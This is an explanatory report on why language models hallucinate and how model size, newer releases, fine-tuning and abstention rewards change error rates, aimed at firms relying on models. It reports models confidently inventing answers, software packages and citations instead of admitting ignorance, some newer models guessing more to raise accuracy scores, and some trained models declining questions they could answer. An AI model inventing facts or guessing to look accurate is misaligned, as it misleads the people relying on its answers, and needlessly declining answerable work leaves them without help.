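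Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the scoring in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. With a penalty of 1, telling GPT-5 about the scoring raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. This suggests it is worth telling a model how serious an error would be. But doing so wasn't nearly enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models scored below zero and would have done better to decline every question.

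A simple safeguard made the model decline to answer if two of its answers to the same question disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score.

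Guessing certainly raises a model's expected accuracy score, but whether this explains why hallucination persists is less certain. The experiment shows only what a developer would do if accuracy were all that mattered. Some developers evidently accept a lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon must decline often to have the 4% hallucination rate described earlier.

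### When a familiar association misleads

Some errors come from missing facts, but a model can also get a question wrong when it has the facts it needs. In July 2026 Hu and colleagues published a test to separate these two kinds of error. They paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that fitted both, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. The model being tested had to choose between the two names without using the web. The researchers also asked it separately about the decisive fact for each scientist.

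Error rates on the 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, answered both separate questions correctly in 76% of cases but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. For each of the eight combinations of model and setting, at most 5.5% of errors occurred in cases where the model also answered both separate questions incorrectly. When the researchers put both profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

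Hu and colleagues propose that a common association in the training data can outweigh the detail that decides the answer. In their example, the model must choose whether Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The mention of relativity may lead the model to choose Einstein even though the sentence rules him out. Fame alone does not explain the errors, because every model did better when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The researchers suspect that narrower associations are responsible, such as those between a person and an award or institution. They couldn't inspect the training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

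In their other test, the question includes the decisive detail. One of the 500 scenarios concerns a toll charged in error. The payroll department scans receipts, while the toll agency needs the original receipt for a refund. When asked what to give payroll, a model chose the original, presumably because expense claims usually require one. The four models' error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36% for DeepSeek. Thirty-eight of the 69 questions about paperwork for rebates, warranties and refunds were missed by at least one model.

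These rates are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary work, because the researchers built the questions to mislead, offered only two answers and gave no credit for declining to answer. Gemini helped write the scientist questions, so its good results on them call for some caution. Developers have also released newer models since then. The pattern is more reliable than the rates because it appeared in all four model families.

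### A forecast for professional questions

A user can often predict whether a model will get a question wrong by considering how often public text states the exact fact and whether the model might give a more familiar answer instead. The ratings below are inferred from the theory and these experiments, not measured, and they assume a model without search tools.

| Type of question | Example | Likely risk | Main reason |
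|---|---|---|---|
| Widely repeated knowledge | What does a balance sheet show? | Low | Many texts give the same answer |
| Rare names and one-off details | When did this small company appoint its finance director? | High | The model may never have seen the fact |
| Exact citations | On which page of the law report does the judgment begin? | High | A network stores exact details unreliably |
| Recent changes | What is the filing fee since last month's increase? | High | Older texts repeat the old figure |
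| Details in a supplied document | What notice period does this lease require? | Moderate | The answer is there, but a more usual one may displace it |
| False premises | Which clause lets the tenant renew? (None does.) | High | The question calls for an answer that does not exist |

Questions about rare names are risky even when they look trivial. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and another "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context. Questions about a firm's internal abbreviations, project names and minor suppliers carry much the same risk.

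Details in a document need more care than the theory alone suggests. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must misreport a text it has been given, since it could check its answer against that text. The near-perfect results with supplied profiles support this view, so it is usually well worth giving the model the document. The toll receipt shows what can still go wrong. A reviewer with limited time should first check terms that depart from the norm, such as a 90-day notice period where most similar leases have 30 days. If the model has only the document's title, the same clause becomes a one-off detail, and the risk of error is high again.

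Models are prone to error on questions with false premises because a model trained to predict the next word tends to continue in the direction of the prompt. Kalai and Vempala give the opening "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. An honest reply would break off and admit ignorance, but ordinary text rarely does that, so a base model will probably supply names. Post-training can teach a model to object to a false premise, and this example does not show how often current models fail to do so.

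Professional questions often contain unchecked assumptions. A solicitor who asks which case established a rule has assumed that some case did. It is safer to ask whether any case established the rule and, if so, which, because the question then allows for the answer "no". Ambiguous questions also need care. If a lease has different notice periods for the landlord and the tenant, a model asked only for "the notice period" can quote the lease accurately and still give the client the wrong date.

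## Whether a larger or newer model hallucinates less

Larger and newer models usually get fewer questions wrong, but they improve far more on some of the risky types of question described above than on others. Some new models also guess more often than the ones they replace, which can cancel part of the benefit.

A firm may have to choose between a small, cheap model and a large one from the same developer, or decide whether to move to a new release. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so a "7B" model has 7 billion. Comparing sizes within one family isolates the effect of size better than comparing releases, because models in a family share most of their design and training. Successive releases can differ in size, training data and post-training at once, so if a new release makes fewer errors, the error rate alone doesn't show which change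 was responsible.

### Two early warnings

In 2021, the largest models that Lin and colleagues tested were the least truthful about common misconceptions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported a broader problem in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). Larger models, and models trained more to follow instructions, avoided questions less and gave wrong answers more often. These changes are closely linked, because when a model stops declining questions beyond its knowledge, most of its new answers to them will be wrong.

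OpenAI reported in its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini that both models hallucinated more than their predecessor, o1. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for o1. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1 (59% against 47%), because it declined less often. The smaller o4-mini gave fewer correct answers than o1 and more wrong ones.

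These models are now old, and their error rates say little about current ones, but some newer releases show the same trade-off.

### Knowing the subject and knowing its details

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model could correctly describe what something is and whether it could get the details right. They drew subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of about 118 million people, places, works and other things. They asked 25 models for overviews of about 200 words including three specified facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. A program compared each overview with a reference description and, if the two differed too much, counted the whole response as a hallucination about the subject. Otherwise it checked the three facts.

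Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters got the subject wrong in 54.75% of their attempted answers, compared with 11.91% for the larger proprietary models. Errors of detail fell less, from about 52% to 27% of the facts checked.

This comparison mixes developers and generations, but two models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family show nearly the same pattern. Errors about the subject fell from 44% in the 8B version to 11% in the 405B version, and errors of detail fell from 52% to 27%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, at 20B and 120B, are closer in size. Errors about the subject fell from 50% in the smaller model to 23% in the larger, but errors of detail fell only from 52% to 42%.

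The detail figures overstate hallucination, because the program also counted a fact as wrong if the model left it out. The program agreed with human judges on about 88% of facts and 79% of subjects, so small differences between models mean little.

The errors that remain are also harder to spot. The share of responses with two or three wrong facts fell from 53% to 19%, but about 40% of the better models' responses still had exactly one. A reviewer may well distrust a company director's profile with three errors, but could easily accept one with only the year of appointment wrong.

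### Requests that nobody could fulfil

For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 impossible programming requests and gave them to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some requests were impossible in theory, such as one for a program that shrinks every possible file without losing information. Others named a software package or feature that does not exist. The right response is to point out the problem, and the table gives the share of requests for which models made something up instead.

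| Type of request | Models up to 7B | 14B to 32B | 80B and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory, or contradictory | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Invented packages, features and other software | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

The difference probably arises because textbooks explain many theoretical limits, which a larger model can learn, while hardly any text states that a particular package was never published. When a user asked for help with the invented JavaScript package "dotenv-vault-lite", 16 of the 17 models accepted it as real. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Such answers can do damage because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to accept.

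The size groups mix model families, and the four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, so part of the improvement may come from newer training methods. Within families, the pattern is less regular. The two gpt-oss models each made something up on 46% of all the requests. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder family, the rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion. That 32-billion-parameter model also did better than DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters and a rate of 53%. A buyer therefore can't assume from size alone that a model will handle such requests better than a smaller one from a different family.

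One large model, MiniMax-M3, did much better with invented packages, accepting only half of the JavaScript and Rust ones. But on 28 of 361 prompts, it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never answered. Dasu and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, which may do better. Looking up the package name in the public registry is an easy safeguard for a model of any size.

Models also made something up more often when a request was phrased as routine work on internal documentation (64%) than when it was phrased as a casual question (about 44%). Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the requests could explain some of this gap. The result still supports the earlier advice to ask whether a thing exists before asking for help with it.

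The same advice may explain a result that seems to conflict with this one. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains enough traces of an obscure real item to encourage a guess, but none of an invented one. The result for package names may differ because the names combine familiar parts and because many of Dasu and colleagues' requests told the model to get on with the task.

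### Professional questions with citations

Fan and colleagues' main test is closer to professional work. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model adds two follow-up questions to each conversation. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge opens the sources and counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or does not support the claim. For programming, the judge checks whether a response contains any invented package, function or installation step.

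Larger models hallucinated less in both families that came in three sizes. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish parameter counts for these models, so the table uses product tiers instead. The models had no web search, and the three GPT-5 models ran without extended reasoning.

| Model | Legal, of claims | Research papers, of claims | Medical guidelines, of claims | Programming, of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
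| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 87% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64% | 93% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% |

These rates are very high partly because the questions are hard and partly because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. From Haiku to Opus, the rate fell by more than half in programming but by only about a tenth for research papers and medical guidelines. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles and function names recur across the web, while the detailed content of a paper usually appears only in its full text. That fits the theory that models do worst on facts that rarely appear in their training data.

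Access to sources reduced hallucination more than model size did. With web search, Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate across the four subjects fell from 60% to 30%. Moving from Haiku to Opus had lowered the rate by only 20 percentage points. For a firm choosing between a slightly better model and reliable access to the documents, access is probably the better investment.

### More reasoning

Many models let the user increase the amount of reasoning before each answer. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46% of claims with reasoning switched off, 29% at the low setting, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Most of the gain came from switching reasoning on. Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed, with 46% at low and 45% at both medium and high. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 77% across the four subjects, compared with 76% for its ordinary model.

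One reason is that models tend to write more when they reason more. Opus cited 734 different references at the low setting and 1,073 at the high setting, all of which somebody has to check.

More reasoning also does little to help a model recall facts. In Artificial Analysis' current test of expert facts, raising Claude Fable 5.2 from its "High" to its "Max" setting increased the share of correct answers from 77% to 79%.

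### Whether long answers from large models are less reliable

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) opens with the sentence "Bigger language models are less reliable." In the study, 11 open-weight models from three families wrote long answers without extended reasoning. A Claude model checked each claim, and Chakrabarti then estimated how the share of false claims changes from the start to the end of an answer.

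The table gives the results for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts. The last two columns are calculated from the first two results.

| Parameters | False claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | False claims at the end | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
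| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The relative increase in error rate is 11 times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest. But the biggest model is still far more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest is at the start. Much of the growth in the relative figure comes from dividing by a smaller starting rate, since an error rate can more than double from 11% but not from 63%. In percentage points, the increase is largest for the 4B model and has no steady trend among larger models.

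The headline is misleading on this test because larger models make fewer false claims overall, even though they lose more of their initial advantage over a long answer. Two other tests support the headline slightly more. Between the 14B and 32B models, the share of supported claims fell from 67% to 65% on biographies and from 42% to 37% on subjects taken from real chatbot conversations. Those tests used only 64 and 48 subjects, so the declines could be due to chance. On both, the 32B model still did far better than the 0.6B model.

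### How one false claim leads to the next

Chakrabarti's explanation for the decline within an answer matters to anyone who uses models to draft long documents. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and predicts each one from the text so far, including what it has already written. Suppose a model is drafting a company history and has not learned when the company was founded. It gives some probability to several years and picks 1987. Nothing in the draft marks that year as a guess, so the model can easily go on to describe how the young firm survived the recession of the early 1990s.

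To study this, Chakrabarti compared each model with a larger one. For a possible next token x, let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives it and o(x) the probability that the larger model gives it. Their disagreement is

d(x) = log p(x) − log o(x)

and, averaged over the tokens that the tested model might choose,

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The first term on the right measures how far apart the two models are on average. The second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much their disagreement varies across candidate tokens. Between 1.7B and 14B parameters, both terms shrank, but risk shrank proportionally less, so its share of the total rose from 31% to 49%.

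Both the disagreement and the tested model's own uncertainty rose sharply at the first false claim in an answer. The model's uncertainty fell halfway back within a single token, while the spread of disagreement took three to five tokens to do the same. Detectors that rely on a model's own uncertainty can therefore miss errors that follow the first one.

False claims tended to come in runs. In answers that contained both true and false claims, the 8B model's next claim was false 29% of the time after a true claim and 50% of the time after a false one. For the 0.6B model, the figures were 74% and 80%. A false claim therefore makes a bigger difference to the accuracy of the next claim in the larger model, although that model is more accurate in both situations.

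Such runs could occur even if one error did not cause the next, because neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure matter. Later claims could also be less accurate because an answer may begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones. To get better evidence of a causal link, Chakrabarti intervened while six models were writing. A program made tokens less likely if the disagreement about them was unusually far from the average, while keeping the average constant. This reduced false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%.

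The experiment supports the explanation but does not prove it. The program used the larger model to decide which tokens to suppress, so some of the benefit may have come from that model's better knowledge. The method is also not a practical remedy, since a firm that can run the larger model could use it to write the answer.

Fan and colleagues found a related problem in conversations. On tasks that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because follow-up questions became narrower. A reviewer who finds a false statement in a draft should check the next few sentences more carefully and correct the error before asking the model to continue. Asking for a long report in separate, narrow parts may also help, though neither study tested this directly.

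### Successive releases

Fan and colleagues also found that a newer model hallucinated less. Without extended reasoning or web search, the average hallucination rate fell from 72% for GPT-5 to 59% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a few months later. With reasoning, it fell from 65% to 54%.

The AA-Omniscience test of expert facts covers a longer period. The models below answered the original set of questions. The shares of wrong answers and the net scores are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues published the GPT-5 figures in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published the figures for the two Claude models on 1 September.

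| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate, of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

In less than a year, the share of wrong answers from the most accurate models fell by about half. Most of this drop came from answering more questions correctly. When GPT-5 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time, and Fable 5.1 still did so 73% of the time. If Fable 5.1 had guessed at GPT-5's rate, it would have been wrong on about 27% of all questions instead of 24%.

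Anthropic's models have become more likely to guess. The company's best model when the test launched, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a hallucination rate of 48% and a net score only slightly above zero, according to Jackson and colleagues. These figures imply that it got roughly a third of the questions right and slightly fewer wrong. Fable 5.1 gets about twice as many right, but only about a quarter fewer wrong.

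Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which states that the model is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates slightly more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. This can be consistent with a slight increase in hallucinations because the rate covers only the questions that a model fails to get right, and Opus 5 had fewer of those. If the 7 points refer to the net score and Opus 5 got about 60% of the questions right, the share of all questions it answered wrongly rose by only about 2 percentage points.

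Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 abstains less than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8% of all questions compared with Fable 5, so the net score did not change. The upgrade is useful for someone who loses little from a wrong answer, such as a researcher looking for leads to check, but it is worse than Fable 5 for someone who asks about a filing deadline and would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

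Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the revised questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly. These results are not directly comparable with the table, but the revision made the test harder, so it can't explain the improvement. Developers could have trained their models on the published questions, but this does not seem to have inflated the scores. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

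### Which errors shrink and which persist

A larger or newer model is most likely to reduce gross misunderstandings, such as describing the wrong company or attempting something well known to be impossible. Errors of detail also become less common, but much more slowly. In studies of model size, the most persistent error is inventing plausible names for things that don't exist, although nobody has yet published the same test on the leading closed models of late 2026.

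A firm that upgrades can therefore spend less time checking whether an answer is about the right thing, but should keep checking names, dates, citations and figures one by one. Before switching, it should run the old and new models on the same sample of its own questions and count right, wrong and declined answers separately. If the new model gives more wrong answers, the firm can try stating in the prompt how serious an error would be, or keep the old model for questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

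## What fine-tuning does to hallucination

The best new models still get some names, dates and citations wrong, and they have rarely been trained on a firm's private files. A firm might therefore fine-tune a model on its own contracts, manuals or past advice. Fine-tuning can teach the model a house style or a type of task, but it is a much less reliable way to supply facts than retrieval. It can also make the model misstate facts it used to get right.

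### Teaching a model facts it did not have

Researchers already suspected that training a model to state unfamiliar facts encourages it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" To find out what the model already knew, they used varied prompts to collect 170 of its answers to each question. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown.

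They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they did little harm until it had learned them. After that, its accuracy on other questions fell almost linearly, by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional tenth of the training set that consisted of unknown facts it had learned.

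In the most extreme case, the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. It then answered 56% of questions about its best-known facts correctly, compared with 96% when they stopped training early. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training set, so training on the locations of places could make the model worse at answering who founded a company.

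Gekhman and colleagues found two simple precautions. A developer can stop training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, or remove facts the model doesn't already know from the training data. Both avoid most of the harm, but the model then learns few new facts, and teaching it new facts may have been the reason for fine-tuning.

### How much a model forgets

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of learning a task from that of learning facts. The main model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The questions asked for a place's country, a country's capital, or the language or origin of an artistic work. The researchers kept only the facts that the model always or never got right, and trained it on 8,000 of each kind. They then tested it on other known facts that they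 had held out of training. A wrong answer on this test counts as a hallucination caused by fine-tuning, because the model could answer the question before.

During the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the new facts, accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers trained it on known facts alone, accuracy remained stable and ended at about 96%. The loss was therefore caused by the new facts rather than by fine-tuning itself.

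Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, scoring 11 to 12 points lower than when they were trained only on known facts. The loss was larger, at 18 to 19 points, on facts that the models had previously got right only some of the time. A specialist field such as lease law probably contains many facts of this kind, so a firm that tests its fine-tuned model only on famous facts could miss much of the loss.

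### Two ways to limit the damage

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which carries information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately and seems to store many of the facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried updating only one part at a time. They also tried self-distillation, which updates the whole model but penalises it for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

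| What the training updated | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward parts only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention parts only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Whole model, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Whole model, known facts only | None taught | 95.8% |

Updating only the attention parts taught the model the task but almost none of the new facts. This could suit a firm that wants reports in its own format and doesn't need the model to memorise their contents. In the two larger models, however, updating all the attention parts still caused forgetting, and the researchers had to restrict training to a single component of attention to prevent it.

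Self-distillation starts with one pass through the known facts. The developer then saves a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, and continues training the other copy, the student, on known and new facts together. Training tries to reduce the total loss

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. L_distill measures how far the student's predictions have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets how much that counts. At each position in the text,

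L_distill = τ² × Σ p_T(x) × log(p_T(x) / p_S(x))

where p_T(x) and p_S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Training uses the average over all positions. The temperature τ adjusts both sets of probabilities first. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the likeliest tokens count for more.

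Suppose that, after this adjustment, the teacher gives "France" 90% and "Italy" 10%. If the student gives 85% and 15%, the sum is about 0.01. If it gives 60% and 40%, the sum is about 0.23, so the penalty is about 20 times as large. The student can still learn a new fact when the improvement in L_task outweighs the penalty. With this method, accuracy on held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

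Methods that restrict the model's parameters instead of its predictions helped much less. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains small additional sets of parameters, left held-out accuracy at 81% to 83%. A firm that buys fine-tuning as a service should ask which method the vendor uses, since the firm may be unable to change the training loss.

The researchers also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses. With standard fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run. The gap was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points with attention-only training. This is encouraging, but the test had only 229 questions. With standard fine-tuning, the model's accuracy fell 2.6 points from where it started, or about six questions, which could be chance.

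### Why new facts disturb old ones

This forgetting has three main explanations. The model may have limited capacity, so that new facts push out old ones. It may learn to answer whether or not it has the facts, because the training examples it copies always give an answer. Or new facts may interfere with old facts about similar things, because the model represents similar names in similar ways.

To compare these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If capacity or copied behaviour were the main cause, both kinds of name should do similar damage, because both add facts to store and train the model to answer questions about places it has never encountered.

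The model learned both kinds completely, but a million facts about realistic names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about random identifiers reduced it by no more than 4. The researchers also made hybrid names by replacing one or two parts of a realistic name with random characters. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the hybrids, and 10.3 for realistic names. The model lost more accuracy when its representations of the new names were closer to those of real cities.

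One explanation is that learning a new fact also shifts the model's answers about other names, in proportion to how much its internal representations of the names overlap. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece would make it slightly more likely to answer "Greece" when asked where Milan is. If this holds for business data, training on thousands of supplier names that resemble those of well-known companies would do more harm than training on thousands of part numbers. Nobody has yet shown this with a firm's records.

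The graded results are good evidence for interference, at least for this kind of fact. They are weaker evidence about copied behaviour in general, because the test covered only questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. The models were also small, and the answers were a few words long. The 15-point loss is therefore a reason to test for forgetting, but a poor predictor of what would happen to a much larger model trained on long legal opinions.

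### What a model learned from a company's documentation

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to what a firm might do. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on 1,260 questions and answers about the company Lamini's software. The model answered about 80% of test questions correctly and 18% incorrectly. Its answers were nearly twice as long as the reference answers, and almost half of the correct ones contained extra details.

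The 80% is less impressive than it seems, because the test questions closely resembled the training questions. To find out what the model had learned, the researchers picked 39 names of functions and settings in the software and gave the model increasingly difficult tests on each name, stopping when it failed.

The model gave an acceptable description of 23 of the 39 functions. It succeeded on 20 of the 23 whose names made their purpose clear, such as "cancel_job", but on only 3 of the 16 others, such as "test_cache". When the researchers described a task and asked which function to use, the model named the right one in 9 cases. They then asked it to choose between the right name and four similar ones, and it chose correctly for only one of the nine. Random guessing would have got about two right.

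The study used an old, small model and a small training set, and GPT-4 graded many of the answers. It also lacks the same tests on the original model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the error rate. But it does show how a firm could overestimate a fine-tuned model's accuracy. A model that has learned to sound like the manual will do well on questions that resemble those in the manual, so a fair test should also include questions that require choosing between similar product names or clauses.

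### Wrong answers when the right one was likely

More facts would not prevent every hallucination, because a model sometimes gives a wrong answer when it had a fair chance of giving the right one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking nine Qwen and Llama models, all fine-tuned to follow instructions, 3,000 short factual questions each. For every wrong answer, they added up the probabilities that the model had assigned, just before it began to write, to all the tokens that could start an accepted form of the right answer.

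The total probability given to tokens that could begin a correct answer was at least 20% in 16% of the smallest models' wrong answers and in 47% of those from the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters. In one case, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a total of about 50% to tokens that could begin one of the cathedral's names, such as "Saint" and "St", but it gave 31% to "Mos", which was more than it gave to any one of those tokens. It chose "Mos" because it always took the most likely token.

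These percentages probably overstate how often the model had learned the answer. In about 80% of the cases, it began with a suitable token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had learned the full answer. The clearer cases, in which even the first token was wrong, made up 2.9% to 10.2% of wrong answers. Their share tended to rise with model size, although larger models gave fewer wrong answers overall.

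Instruction tuning seems to contribute to larger models' confidence in wrong answers. In the clearer cases, the probability of the wrong first token rose with model size from about 0.3 to between 0.49 and 0.57 in the tuned models, but stayed near 0.3 in the base models. Tuning makes a large model answer decisively when it is right, and may have the same effect when it is wrong.

### Training a model to decline

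Ordinary fine-tuning can also train a model out of saying "I don't know", because a typical training set has an answer to every question. Wei, Yang and colleagues measured this effect and tested a remedy in *TruthRL* (2025). They trained two small models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four such sets. The table gives the average results without retrieval, as shares of all questions. The "declined" column is calculated from the other two.

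| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Reward that treats declining as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Reward that treats declining as neutral | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
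| Reward that treats declining as an error | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Reward that treats declining as neutral | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The remedy gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. During training, the model answers the same question several times, and responses that score above the group's average become more likely. If every attempt is either a wrong guess or "I don't know", the model learns to decline. If declining also scored −1, all these attempts would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them.

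Per 100 questions, this training removed about 33 wrong answers and one right answer for Llama, and about 48 wrong answers and four right ones for Qwen. But Llama declined about half of the questions and Qwen about two thirds, and someone still has to deal with those. About 40% of the answers that the two models did give were wrong. The results were better when the researchers supplied retrieved documents. Llama's wrong answers then fell from 54% to 19%, and its right answers rose from 38% to 44%.

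Models seem to keep their ability to recognise unanswerable questions after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions from a fine-tuned model's internal activity, even though the model had become worse at declining the unanswerable ones. About 60 training steps on suitable examples restored much of the model's tendency to decline them. This suggests that a firm could repair such a model without starting again.

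A firm that writes its own training examples could also replace answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. Right answers fell from 43% to 36% of all test questions, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a refinement that accounts for how well the model knows each fact, and reports accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

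This relabelling can make a model decline questions it is able to answer. When Wei and colleagues tried a version of it on Llama, the model declined 91% of the questions in a school-level maths test, although it had previously answered 83% of them correctly. Their own method avoided this and left maths accuracy slightly higher, at 85%.

A model trained with a larger penalty for wrong answers becomes more cautious, for the same reason that such a penalty makes declining worthwhile in a test. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult maths problems with several penalties. With no penalty, the model answered 11.4% of the problems wrongly. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 6.25%, while right answers fell only from about 89% to 88%. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and got only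 about 63% right. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle.

When training rewards models for declining to answer, a weaker model can start declining every question sooner than a stronger one. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and up to 0.3 for declining. With the reward for declining set at 0.3, the weaker model declined every question, while the stronger model's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% and its right answers fell from 67.5% to 48%.

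The expected scores for answering and declining may explain the difference. The weaker model initially got 46.8% of questions right and 53.2% wrong, so it would earn an average of −0.06 points per question by answering everything and 0.3 by declining everything. The stronger model would earn 0.35 by answering everything, so it had less to gain from declining. The test had only about 100 questions, but a firm can do the same calculation before it chooses a reward.

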